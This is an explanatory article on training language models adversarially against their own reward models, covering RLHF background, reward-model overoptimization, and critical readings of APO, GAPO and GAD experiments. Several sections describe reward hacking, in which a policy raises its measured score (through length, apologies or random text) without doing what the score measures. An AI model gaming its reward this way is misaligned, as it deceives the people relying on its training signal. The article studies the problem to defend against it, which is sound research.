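# Adversarial training of a language model against its own reward model as an alignment method

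## Background: reward models, distribution shift and adversarial training

Adversarial training of a language model against its own reward model is a proposed method of AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. It trains two neural networks in turn. The first is the language model, which researchers call the *policy* because it defines a probability distribution over answers to any prompt. Training reshapes that distribution. The second is the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score meant to reflect human preference. In one phase, the policy learns to write answers that score highly. In the next, the reward model learns to score those answers below a fixed set of good ones, the *gold answers*, which people or a stronger model wrote in advance. Proponents hope the reward model can keep up with the policy as it changes, without new human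 judgments.

The method combines two older ideas, the reward model from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and the practice of training two networks against each other from generative adversarial networks.

### Reward models and the KL penalty

Developers who use RLHF usually start from a language model that has already learned to imitate written demonstrations. They sample two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. The result is a *preference pair*: a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The reward model $r$ learns from many such pairs through the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. The loss turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person prefers one answer, and then penalises the reward model when that probability is low for the answer the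 person did prefer:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

Suppose the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. The difference of 1 gives the person's choice a probability of about 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. Had the person chosen the other answer, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would move the scores in the opposite direction. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same results, because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The absolute level of a reward therefore has no meaning.

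Once the reward model can score answers, the policy $\pi$ trains to maximise the average score minus a cost for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the starting policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To compute it, take the ratio of the policy's probability of writing an answer to the reference's, and average the logarithm of that ratio over the policy's own answers. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference to write some answer, the logarithm is log 10, about 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the reward for that answer falls by 0.23 points. This *KL penalty* discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single top-scoring answer.

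### Why a reward model goes out of date

The preference pairs come from the starting policy or another model, and each training step moves the policy further from them, until it writes answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. This growing gap is called *distribution shift*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) illustrate the danger with length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers were always better among the training pairs, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and a policy that maximises the score will keep lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. Raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is called *reward hacking*.

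*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case of reward hacking to an odder flaw, in which the reward model had learned to favour answers containing apologies. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a separate policy to search for such flaws in three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. Its attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time, and the bad answers that scored highly included some without punctuation and some with random text in the middle. This shows that strong reward models have many flaws, but the success rate is not an estimate of how often hacking happens in practice, because ordinary training does not search for flaws so directly.

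Gao and colleagues measured how the damage grows. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the human judge. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the judge's comparisons, and then optimised policies against these smaller proxies. The judge's score rose at first, reached a peak and fell, even as the proxy's score went on climbing. For reinforcement learning the judge's score followed

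$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the starting policy and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so a policy could travel further from its starting point before its answers got worse. The KL penalty did less than one might expect. In these experiments it worked like early stopping: the policy did not go as far, but at any given distance the judge rated its answers no higher. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on training settings.

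Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so these methods also overoptimize. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that standard RLHF may not reach the best policy even with unlimited training data, because the data come from the wrong distribution. It proposes reweighting the existing pairs to resemble what the current policy writes, which requires no new labels.

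Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the gain achievable with more labels grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on the policy's KL divergence. They varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as judge. Over that 500-fold range, $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only about 40%. A plain $\log M$ curve fits the results for their smallest model almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact shape. They used no human labels and selected among a fixed model's answers instead of training a policy. Their theory also assumes that pairs are chosen independently of the rewards, and they leave adaptive collection, the case closest to an adversarial game, to future work.

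The usual remedy for distribution shift is to sample answers from the current policy, have people compare them, refit the reward model and repeat. Data collected this way are called *on-policy*. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula without running the experiment. If the constants stay the same from round to round and the distances add up, splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds raises the final score by $b\,d \log k$. Going from one round to four therefore raises the score as much as going from four to sixteen. Each round needs a fresh batch of labels large enough to train on, and in their experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Training also has to wait for the annotators. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023), an early proposal for a game between the policy and the reward model, gives this delay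 as one of its motives.

### Generative adversarial networks and imitation

The idea of letting two networks improve each other comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a *generator* $G$ turns random noise $z$ into samples such as images. A *discriminator* $D$ takes a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. They play a min-max game:

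$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The discriminator's updates raise this quantity by giving real samples high probabilities and generated samples low ones. The generator's updates lower it by producing samples to which the discriminator gives high probabilities. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, each improving in response to the other. In theory, if both models have unlimited capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, the generator ends up reproducing the data distribution and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere.

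In practice, the algorithm alternates a few discriminator updates with one generator update, and the two have to improve at a similar pace. If the discriminator gets far ahead, it rejects every generated sample with near certainty and the generator gets almost no gradient. If the generator trains too long without a discriminator update, it may produce only a narrow range of samples that the discriminator accepts, a failure now known as *mode collapse*.

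Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, carried the game over to behaviour. Their method, known as GAIL, starts from recordings of an expert performing a task, with no reward of any kind. A discriminator learns to tell the learner's actions $a$ in situations $s$ from the expert's, and its output becomes the signal for reinforcement learning:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

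Here $D$ is high for the learner, the reverse of the GAN convention, so $-\log D$ acts as a reward. $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, which favours varied behaviour. Each round samples the learner's behaviour, updates the discriminator, and then updates the policy, with a KL limit to keep the step small. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of expert data tried, while plain supervised copying stayed below 60% of expert performance. Copying did better than GAIL on a simple reaching task. GAIL saved expert data but needed about as much interaction with the environment as reinforcement learning on the true reward.

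GAIL becomes the game described at the start of this section when the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole answer. The *discriminator* is then a reward model that learns to rank gold answers above the policy's answers, which serve as *negatives*.

### Adversarial training on text

In the original GAN method, an image generator learns from the gradient of the discriminator's output, which gives the direction in which each pixel should change slightly. Text can't be changed slightly in this way, because a language model picks tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, and there are no intermediate tokens between "cat" and "dog". *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) avoids this problem by treating the generator as a reinforcement-learning policy. Its algorithm samples a sequence, uses the discriminator's probability that the sequence is real as the reward, and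 makes choices that led to high rewards more likely. This requires only the value of the reward, not its derivative with respect to the text.

Reinforcement learning of this kind works better with a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, so that only answers that score above it become more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the usual algorithm in RLHF, estimates the baseline by training another network, typically about as large as the policy. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, instead samples a group of answers to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. It subtracts that average from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and applies the result to every token in the answer. Standard GRPO also puts the KL penalty into the loss, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning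 from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

Early text GANs did badly once researchers compared them fairly. Their developers had mostly reported the quality of single samples and ignored variety. In *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), Caccia and colleagues pointed out that any language model can trade variety for quality by lowering its sampling temperature, which makes likely words even likelier. On a synthetic test where lower scores are better, SeqGAN scored 8.74 and a model trained by ordinary next-word prediction scored 9.40. At a temperature of 0.4, the ordinary model scored 5.50 with no further training. When Caccia and colleagues measured both quality and variety over a range of temperatures, ordinary training beat the GANs across the whole range. They also found that most of the official GAN code was prone to extreme mode collapse. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed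 the gap but did not clearly close it.

Pretrained models changed the result somewhat. *TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2020) used two of them, GPT-2 as the generator and RoBERTa as the discriminator. Putting these into the older methods did not work, so TextGAIL added PPO, mixed human-written text into the generator's training, and had the discriminator compare a real and a generated answer to the same prompt, much as the Bradley-Terry loss does. Human raters preferred TextGAIL to ordinary fine-tuning by 59.6% to 34.6% on writing sentences from given concepts, and by 60.5% to 23.4% on story endings. They showed no significant preference on two tasks without a prompt. Alignment resembles the two tasks with prompts, since an assistant always answers a prompt, but the outputs in those tasks averaged only about eleven words.

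### An active reward function, and what researchers dispute

The safety argument for adversarial reward models predates most of this work on text. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) observed that a learning system may be a powerful agent while its reward function is static and cannot respond to attempts to game it. They proposed making the reward function an agent too, one that looks for cases the system rates highly and a human would rate low, and noted the similarity to GANs. They added that the checking agent would have to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks. They did not build it, and Bukharin and colleagues judge that doing so with human annotators would be expensive and difficult.

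The game between policy and reward model avoids the expense of having people review the new answers. Instead, training assumes that a gold answer is better than whatever the policy wrote. This assumption is safe while the policy is weak, but becomes less safe as the policy's answers approach the gold ones in quality.

Researchers have reached four conclusions about what to do. Some would retrain the reward model against the policy's own answers while keeping it fitted to human preference pairs. Some would drop the preference pairs and learn from example answers alone. Others would use a discriminator only alongside an independent check, such as unit tests for code. A fourth group would not train the policy and the reward model together, and would instead strengthen or correct the reward model by other means. The choice depends on whether the discriminator measures human preference or only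 resemblance to the gold answers, whether alternating training stays stable, and whether a reward model that adapts to the policy prevents reward hacking, all of which are disputed.

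## The case for retraining the reward model against the policy's own answers

APO, which a team at Tencent introduced in *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, is the main proposal for a reward model that adapts but still fits human preference pairs. In ordinary RLHF, the policy generates thousands of new answers during training, and a fixed reward model scores them but isn't trained on them, because nobody has labelled them. APO labels them by assuming that the gold answer to each prompt is better than the policy's. It also keeps training the reward model on the original human pairs so that its scores continue to match human preferences.

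In principle, retraining on the policy's own answers corrects the reward model's errors where they matter most. Suppose the reward model overrates apologies and the policy learns to apologise in every answer. In the next round, those answers become negatives, paired with gold answers that rarely apologise. The reward model scores the negatives higher, so its error on these pairs is large, and training lowers the score it gives to apologies.

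### From the min-max game to a training loss

APO states the game as a min-max problem with two constraints:

$$\min_{r}\,\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{gold}}[r(x,y)]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) < \eta_1, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q_r) < \eta_2$$

The policy is trained to raise its average score relative to the gold answers, and the reward model is trained to lower it. The constraint with $\eta_1$ is the usual limit on how far the policy may move from its reference model. The constraint with $\eta_2$, called the *preference anchor*, lets the reward model lower the scores of the policy's answers only as long as it still predicts human choices well. Here $P$ is the true probability that people prefer one answer to another, and $Q_r$ is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula derives from the reward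 model's scores. GAIL has no similar constraint, since only the expert's examples constrain its discriminator.

The first step in deriving a trainable loss is to hold the policy fixed. The limit on the policy then does not affect the reward model, which has to maximise the average gap $r(x, y_{\text{gold}}) - r(x, y_\pi)$ between the scores of a gold answer and a policy answer to the same prompt. This gap has no upper bound, because multiplying every score by ten makes it ten times larger. To keep training stable, APO replaces the raw gap with the Bradley-Terry loss, which flattens out once the gold answer scores well above the policy's.

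The anchor needs one more step. By definition,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q_r) = \mathbb{E}_P[\log P] - \mathbb{E}_P[\log Q_r]$$

and the reward model can change only the last term. Estimated on human preference pairs, that term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Turning the constraint into a penalty with weight $\beta_2$ gives the loss that APO uses in practice:

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{gold}}) - r(x,y_{\pi})\big)\big] \;-\; \beta_2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

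where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The two halves have the same form and differ only in where the pairs come from. In the first, the training procedure decides which answer is better, and in the second a person did.

If a gold answer scores 1.0 and the policy's answer 1.5, the loss in the first half is 0.97, and the gradient raises the gold score relative to the policy's with a strength of 0.62. If the gold answer scores 3 and the policy's answer 0, the loss is 0.05 and the strength 0.05. Most of the training signal therefore comes from policy answers that the reward model currently overrates, which is desirable in a defence against reward hacking. However, because the algorithm replaces the raw gap with the Bradley-Terry loss, it no longer solves the min-max problem exactly, so theorems about the original game do not automatically apply to it.

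When the reward model is fixed instead, the gold term is constant, so the policy is trained on the standard RLHF objective from the previous section. This half of the round can use any existing policy training method.

### One round of training

In each round, the policy writes several answers to every prompt that has a gold answer, and each of these forms a pair with the gold answer. The reward model then trains on the new pairs together with the old human ones. In the main version of APO, it starts each round from the same pretrained network rather than from the previous round's reward model.

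The round then moves to a separate set of prompts, which need no gold answers. The policy writes four answers to each, the new reward model scores them, and the policy learns from the scores. The Tencent team tried three ways of doing this:

- Rejection sampling keeps the highest-scoring of the four answers and fine-tunes the policy on it as though it were a human demonstration.
- RRHF penalises the policy whenever it gives a lower-scoring answer a higher probability than a higher-scoring one, and also fine-tunes on the best answer.
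- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a better and a worse answer and raises the policy's probability of the better one relative to the worse, with both probabilities measured against the reference model.

All three use the scores only to rank answers. PPO and GRPO also depend on the size of the score differences, but the team left PPO out because it lacked the computing power. This limits the evidence that the reward model can adapt to the policy. In these experiments, a round is a full pass over the policy's training prompts, and the reward model is retrained only at the end of each round. Online reinforcement learning would change the policy continuously, and these results don't show how often the reward model would then need retraining.

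### The experiment

The data came from Helpful and Harmless, a public set of conversations in which annotators chose the better of two assistant replies. After cleaning, it has about 86,000 training prompts and 4,700 test prompts. The researchers trained the reward model on 20,000 of the training prompts with their human choices, and used the other 66,000, without the choices, as prompts for the policy. The reward model therefore never trains on the prompts where the policy will exploit its errors, and has to generalise to them.

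GPT-4 wrote the gold answers for the 20,000 reward-model prompts. The policies were two 7-billion-parameter models: Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, and Alpaca-2, which the team made by applying the same tuning to LLaMA-2. The reward models also started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Each baseline used the same policy method with an ordinary reward model trained only on the 20,000 human pairs.

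The team trained two more reward models to serve as judges. The first was trained on all 86,000 human pairs, and the second on those pairs plus two more preference sets, one of them built with GPT-4. The table shows the second judge's average scores after one round.

| Starting model | Before alignment | Policy method | Ordinary reward model | APO reward model | Fine-tuning on gold answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
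| Alpaca | 1.246 | Rejection sampling | 1.546 | 1.610 | 2.179 |
| Alpaca | 1.246 | RRHF | 1.719 | 1.988 | 2.179 |
| Alpaca | 1.246 | DPO | 2.345 | 2.614 | 2.179 |
| Alpaca-2 | 1.272 | Rejection sampling | 1.582 | 1.623 | 2.310 |
| Alpaca-2 | 1.272 | RRHF | 2.201 | 2.302 | 2.310 |
| Alpaca-2 | 1.272 | DPO | 2.445 | 2.633 | 2.310 |

APO beats the ordinary reward model in all six comparisons. The largest lead in the table, 0.27, means the judge would prefer a typical APO answer about 57% of the time, by the Bradley-Terry formula. The leads for rejection sampling correspond to 51 or 52%. Switching from rejection sampling to DPO helped far more than switching reward models did.

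The judge trained only on the human pairs also scores APO higher in every comparison, but sometimes by less. For Alpaca with DPO, APO's lead is 0.07, compared with 0.27 under the other judge. One possible reason is that the other judge was trained on data built with GPT-4 and so somewhat favored the style of the gold answers. For Alpaca-2 with DPO, however, the two judges give similar leads (0.19 and 0.16).

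GPT-4 also compared the aligned versions of Alpaca-2 with the unaligned one. With DPO, the share of wins rose from 68.9% under the ordinary reward model to 74.2% under APO, and with RRHF it rose from 62.8% to 69.6%. With rejection sampling, the share of wins rose only from 35.8% to 36.4%, and the share of losses rose by about as much. DPO's losses stayed at 14.9%, so its extra wins came from ties. Differences of five to seven points are well beyond chance if GPT-4 judged all 4,700 test prompts. But GPT-4 also wrote most of the gold answers, so it may favor a policy's answers because they resemble its own.

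Human judgment would settle that doubt, but there is little of it. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* reports that annotators who compared answers to 100 test prompts also favoured the APO versions. With 100 prompts, however, a win rate near one half has a margin of error of about ten percentage points in either direction, so an advantage of the size GPT-4 found would be hard to confirm.

### Does it need no additional annotation?

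The published abstract of *Adversarial Preference Optimization* states that the reward model adapts "without any additional annotation". This is true of preference labels, since nobody compares new answers in any round. But the method needs a gold answer for each of the 20,000 reward-model prompts, and the ordinary reward model did not have these answers. So although the comparison holds the number of human preference pairs equal, APO has an extra source of information.

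Gold answers were easy to obtain here because a much stronger model existed. The team assumed that GPT-4's answers were good enough to serve as gold for 7-billion-parameter models, which is reasonable, but developers training the strongest model available have no such teacher. They would have to pay people to write good answers, which usually takes longer than choosing between two. They would only have to pay once, though, since every later round can reuse the same answers.

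GPT-4 could not supply all the gold answers. Many of the prompts try to draw out harmful replies, and about 5,000 calls to GPT-4 failed because the conversations broke OpenAI's content rules. For these, the researchers wrote a few stock refusals and picked one at random each time. Where GPT-4 gave only a bare refusal, they asked it "why?" to get a fuller answer. For about 1,700 prompts that still had no reply from GPT-4, they used the better of the two original answers. If each failed call was a different prompt, up to a quarter of the gold answers repeat a handful of fixed texts. A reward model can learn to recognise those texts without learning when a refusal is appropriate.

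On the 4,700 human test pairs, the ordinary reward model agreed with the human choice 63.04% of the time, and the judge trained on all 86,000 human pairs agreed 72.34% of the time. The APO reward model reached 66.73% after one round and 67.56% after three. The gold answers therefore produced somewhat less than half of the improvement that 66,000 more human comparisons did. That is a worthwhile gain for a developer who can get gold answers cheaply from a stronger model, but the extra human labels still contained a great deal of information that the gold answers did not.

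### Is the gold better spent on plain fine-tuning?

Anyone who has 20,000 excellent answers can also train the policy to imitate them. This control, in the last column of the table, is the most demanding comparison in the paper. Fine-tuning Alpaca on the gold answers scored 2.179. Only APO with DPO did better, at 2.614. APO with RRHF scored 1.988, and APO with rejection sampling scored much less than fine-tuning. For Alpaca-2, APO with RRHF roughly tied with fine-tuning on one judge (2.302 against 2.310) and beat it on the other (1.813 against 1.696).

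The Tencent team concluded that gold answers can help more when used in APO than in direct fine-tuning, and cited both RRHF and DPO in support. The results support this clearly for DPO but only partly for RRHF. Even for DPO, the comparison overstates the benefit of adversarial training, because DPO with the ordinary reward model, which never saw a gold answer, already outscored direct fine-tuning on the gold answers, by 2.345 to 2.179 for Alpaca and 2.445 to 2.310 for Alpaca-2. On both models, that gain is about two fifths of the lead that APO with DPO has over fine-tuning.

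The experiments do not include a more informative control, which would fine-tune the policy on the gold answers and then apply DPO with the ordinary reward model. That pipeline would use the same data as APO without the adversarial game. If it scored 2.6 or more, a developer would have little reason to retrain the reward model, at least for a single round.

### Does the reward model keep up with the policy?

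The one-round results cannot support APO's central claim that the reward model adapts as the policy changes. In the first round, the negatives come from the policy before any update. The reward model learns to score GPT-4's answers above those of the initial Alpaca model, and the policy then trains against this reward model for one pass. The reward model is not retrained on the updated policy's answers. The gains in the table show the value of adding pairs of gold and weaker answers to a reward model's training data, which a developer could do once before freezing the reward model.

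The RRHF results support the same conclusion. According to the table in *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, the reward model used for Alpaca with RRHF had learned from negatives that Alpaca-2 wrote, and the one used for Alpaca-2 had learned from negatives that Alpaca wrote. Unless this is a misprint, APO raised the scores of Alpaca and Alpaca-2 using negatives from a different but similar model.

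Evidence on adaptation must come from later rounds, which the team ran only for Alpaca with rejection sampling. The reward model's accuracy on human pairs was as follows.

| Reward model | Source of negatives | 4,700 test pairs | 10,000 validation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 63.04% | 63.18% |
| APO, round 1 | Alpaca before alignment | 66.73% | 65.97% |
| APO, round 2 | Alpaca after one round | 67.07% | 66.26% |
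| APO, round 3 | Alpaca after two rounds | 67.56% | 66.74% |

The 3.7-point jump in the first round is too large to be sampling noise. At an accuracy of 67%, the standard error on 4,700 pairs is $\sqrt{0.67 \times 0.33 / 4700}$, or about 0.7 percentage points. Longer training does not explain the jump either, because when the team trained the ordinary reward model further without the gold-and-policy pairs, its accuracy rose only to 63.53%. So the reward model learned something about human preference from the new pairs, even though no human had judged them. This is the best evidence for the method, but the gain depends on the preference anchor. Without the anchor, accuracy fell below that of the ordinary reward model.

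The later gains, 0.34 and 0.49 points, are each smaller than the standard error. The validation pairs show the same slow rise, which makes pure chance less likely, but with only one training run per round, the results can't separate a small benefit of fresh negatives from chance variation between runs. The reward model may also have had little to adapt to. Rejection sampling changed the policy less than the other two methods, to judge by its scores, and the researchers cut the policy's learning rate from 5 millionths in the first round to 0.9 millionths in the third. A policy that changed faster would be a better test of fresh negatives.

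A larger difficulty is that these accuracies are measured on old answers from the Helpful and Harmless dataset, whereas a reward model that adapts to the policy should get better at judging the policy's current answers. The results show that the reward model still predicts human preferences on the old pairs after learning from the new negatives, but it could still misjudge the new answers badly. The direct test would be to have people compare pairs of answers from each round's policy and measure how often that round's reward model agrees with them. A few hundred comparisons per round would be enough to detect a large effect.

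That test would also expose a mismatch between how APO trains the reward model and how APO uses it. The adversarial training pairs always compare a gold answer with a policy answer, and the difference in quality is often large. During the policy's turn, the reward model has to rank four answers from the same policy, which may differ only slightly. The adversarial pairs don't train it to make these finer distinctions, so it has to rely on the human pairs, or on features of GPT-4's answers that some of the policy's answers happen to share.

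The APO reward models were less well calibrated than the ordinary reward model. When a well-calibrated reward model gives one answer a 70% chance of being preferred, it is right about 70% of the time. The expected calibration error, which averages the gap between such predictions and the observed frequencies, was 0.019 for the ordinary reward model and between 0.025 and 0.033 for the APO reward models. These errors are small and could hardly affect policy methods that only rank answers, but they could matter more for PPO or GRPO, where an exaggerated difference in score makes the update too large.

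The only direct evidence that repeated rounds help the policy is a single comparison. Over three rounds of rejection sampling, the policy trained with APO increased its lead over the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. Adapting the reward model to the policy could explain this, but so could a better first-round APO reward model whose advantage built up as the policy trained against it for longer. Running the same three rounds with the first-round APO reward model frozen would distinguish between the two explanations.

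### Extending the game to written constraints

The same game may work better when a prompt sets explicit conditions, because preference is a loosely defined target. In *GAPO*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied it to prompts with constraints, such as a word limit or a rule that a product description must use all the listed facts and add no others. To make negatives, they altered the constraints in a prompt so that its good answer no longer satisfied them. The reward model learns to give the good answer a 1 with its true prompt and a 0 with the altered one. Because the answer is identical in both cases, the reward model can't rely on its style and has to check it against the prompt. After a warm-up on such examples, training alternates between the reward model and the policy, which learns by PPO, and the policy's own answers join the data with a label of 0. The altered prompts stay in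 the mix throughout and serve the same purpose as the human preference pairs in APO.

GAPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 57.8% to 83.9% on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions about format, length and keywords. Fine-tuning on good answers reached 78.3%, and PPO with a fixed reward model reached 75.6%. Because a program checks the answers, a learned judge's bias cannot distort these scores. However, the test has only 108 prompts, and the reported percentages imply about 180 separate instructions, so the lead over fine-tuning is ten instructions. DPO scored 33.3%, far below the original model, which suggests that it was poorly suited to the data and makes it a weak baseline.

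On product descriptions, human raters found that 89% of GAPO's outputs met both conditions, against 81% for PPO and 60% for fine-tuning, but GPT-4o's ratings of GAPO and PPO were almost the same (90.2 and 89.7). Much of the improvement came from the altered prompts rather than the adversarial training. On a learned judge's scale, replacing ordinary preference pairs with altered prompts raised PPO from 78.5 to 89.4, and replacing PPO with GAPO on the same data added another 6 points. Those 6 points can't be attributed to retraining the reward model alone, because the two methods also used different types of reward model. PPO used a 7-billion-parameter language model, while GAPO used a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder, a network that reads the prompt and answer together in both directions.

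GAPO's labelling becomes a bigger problem as the policy improves, because even a policy answer that satisfies every constraint enters the reward model's training data with a label of 0. In the most successful run, the reward model's score for the policy's answers still climbed from near 0 to about 0.95 and then levelled off. In GAN theory the discriminator should end at one half, so a score of 0.95 for answers labelled 0 looks more like a reward model that has fallen behind than the balanced training Gu and colleagues infer from the plateau. They also found that the method works best on a policy that already writes coherent answers, because incoherent ones make poor negatives. Training the policy, the reward model and PPO's baseline network together, they report, takes considerably more computing power than ordinary preference training.

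## The case for learning from example answers alone

APO needs human preference pairs to keep its reward model accurate. A second group of researchers argues that good example answers are enough. A discriminator learns to tell them from the policy's own answers, and its score serves as the policy's only reward. This is essentially GAIL applied to language models. Examples are often easier to obtain than comparisons, because a stronger model can write them on request and large archives of poems, solved mathematics problems and grant abstracts already exist.

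The case for a discriminator depends on whether it gets something out of the examples that plain fine-tuning, which is simpler and cheaper, misses.

### How a classifier becomes a reward

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, explain the difference through two versions of the KL divergence. Let $p(y|x)$ be the distribution that the example answers come from. Fine-tuning makes the examples as probable as possible under the policy, which is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$. Adversarial training can minimise the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$. To compute that directly, one would need to know how probable each of the policy's answers is under $p$, and a collection of texts doesn't contain this information. A classifier can estimate it. If $D(x,y)$ is the probability that an answer is an example and not the policy's, the best possible classifier satisfies

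$$D^*(x,y) = \frac{p(y|x)}{p(y|x)+\pi(y|x)}, \qquad \log\frac{D^*}{1-D^*} = \log\frac{p(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}$$

The second quantity, averaged over the policy's own answers, is exactly $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$, so it can serve as the reward. Suppose one kind of answer makes up 10% of the examples and 40% of the policy's output. Its reward is log(0.1/0.4), or −1.39, so the policy learns to write it less often. A kind that makes up 30% of the examples and 10% of the policy's output has a reward of log 3, or 1.10.

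The two divergences lead to different compromises when the policy is too weak to match $p$ exactly. Fine-tuning penalises the policy heavily for every example to which it assigns low probability, so a small model spreads its probability over everything the examples contain, including answers it can't write well. The reverse divergence mainly penalises the policy for producing answers that would be improbable among the examples, so the policy can concentrate on the kinds of good answer it can write well and leave out the rest.

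Sun and van der Schaar considered adversarial training unstable and compute-intensive, so they trained one fixed classifier instead of training the two models in alternation. They used it for best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and keeps the one that scores highest. They warned that a classifier trained to tell GPT-4's example answers from the policy's may learn to recognise GPT-4's choice of verbs and formatting instead of quality. Their positives were therefore answers from the policy after fine-tuning on the examples, and their negatives were answers from the same model before fine-tuning. Both sets share that model's habits, so they differ mostly because of the examples.

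On the Helpful and Harmless data, this classifier, trained without preference labels, did about as well as a reward model trained on human preferences. With GPT-4 as judge, its selections won 42% of comparisons and lost 23% on harmlessness, and won 32% and lost 38% on helpfulness. The models were small (GPT-2 and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma), and GPT-4 both wrote the examples and judged the results. The later methods in this group nevertheless compare the example answers with the policy's, which Sun and van der Schaar warned against.

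### Generative Adversarial Distillation

A team at Microsoft developed Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) for *black-box distillation*, in which a smaller model, the student, learns from the text of a larger one, the teacher, without access to its internal probabilities. The usual approach is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, treat the student as the policy and the teacher's answers as gold, and set up the game

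$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma\big(D(x,y_{\text{gold}}) - D(x,y_{\pi})\big)\big]$$

This is the first half of APO's loss, without the preference anchor. With unlimited data and capacity, the discriminator's score would equal $\log(p/\pi)$ plus a constant for each prompt. GRPO's baseline cancels that constant, so in this ideal case GAD gives the same reward as the formula above.

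The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added scoring head, a layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token into a single number. At each step, the student writes eight answers to every prompt in a batch of 256. The discriminator scores them, GRPO updates the student on those scores, and the discriminator then trains on all eight answers, each paired with that prompt's gold answer. GAD updates its discriminator at every step, about 1,600 times in all, whereas APO retrained its reward model once per pass through the data. Before this adversarial training begins, both networks go through a warm-up epoch in which the student fine-tunes on the gold answers.

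The Microsoft team took 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to them. The students were Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For evaluation, GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test prompt, then rated both that answer and the student's. The table gives average scores on 500 held-out LMSYS prompts and on three other sets of instructions. GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7 on the LMSYS prompts and 49.8 on the other sets.

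| Student | LMSYS: before | LMSYS: fine-tuning | LMSYS: GAD | Other sets: before | Other sets: fine-tuning | Other sets: GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
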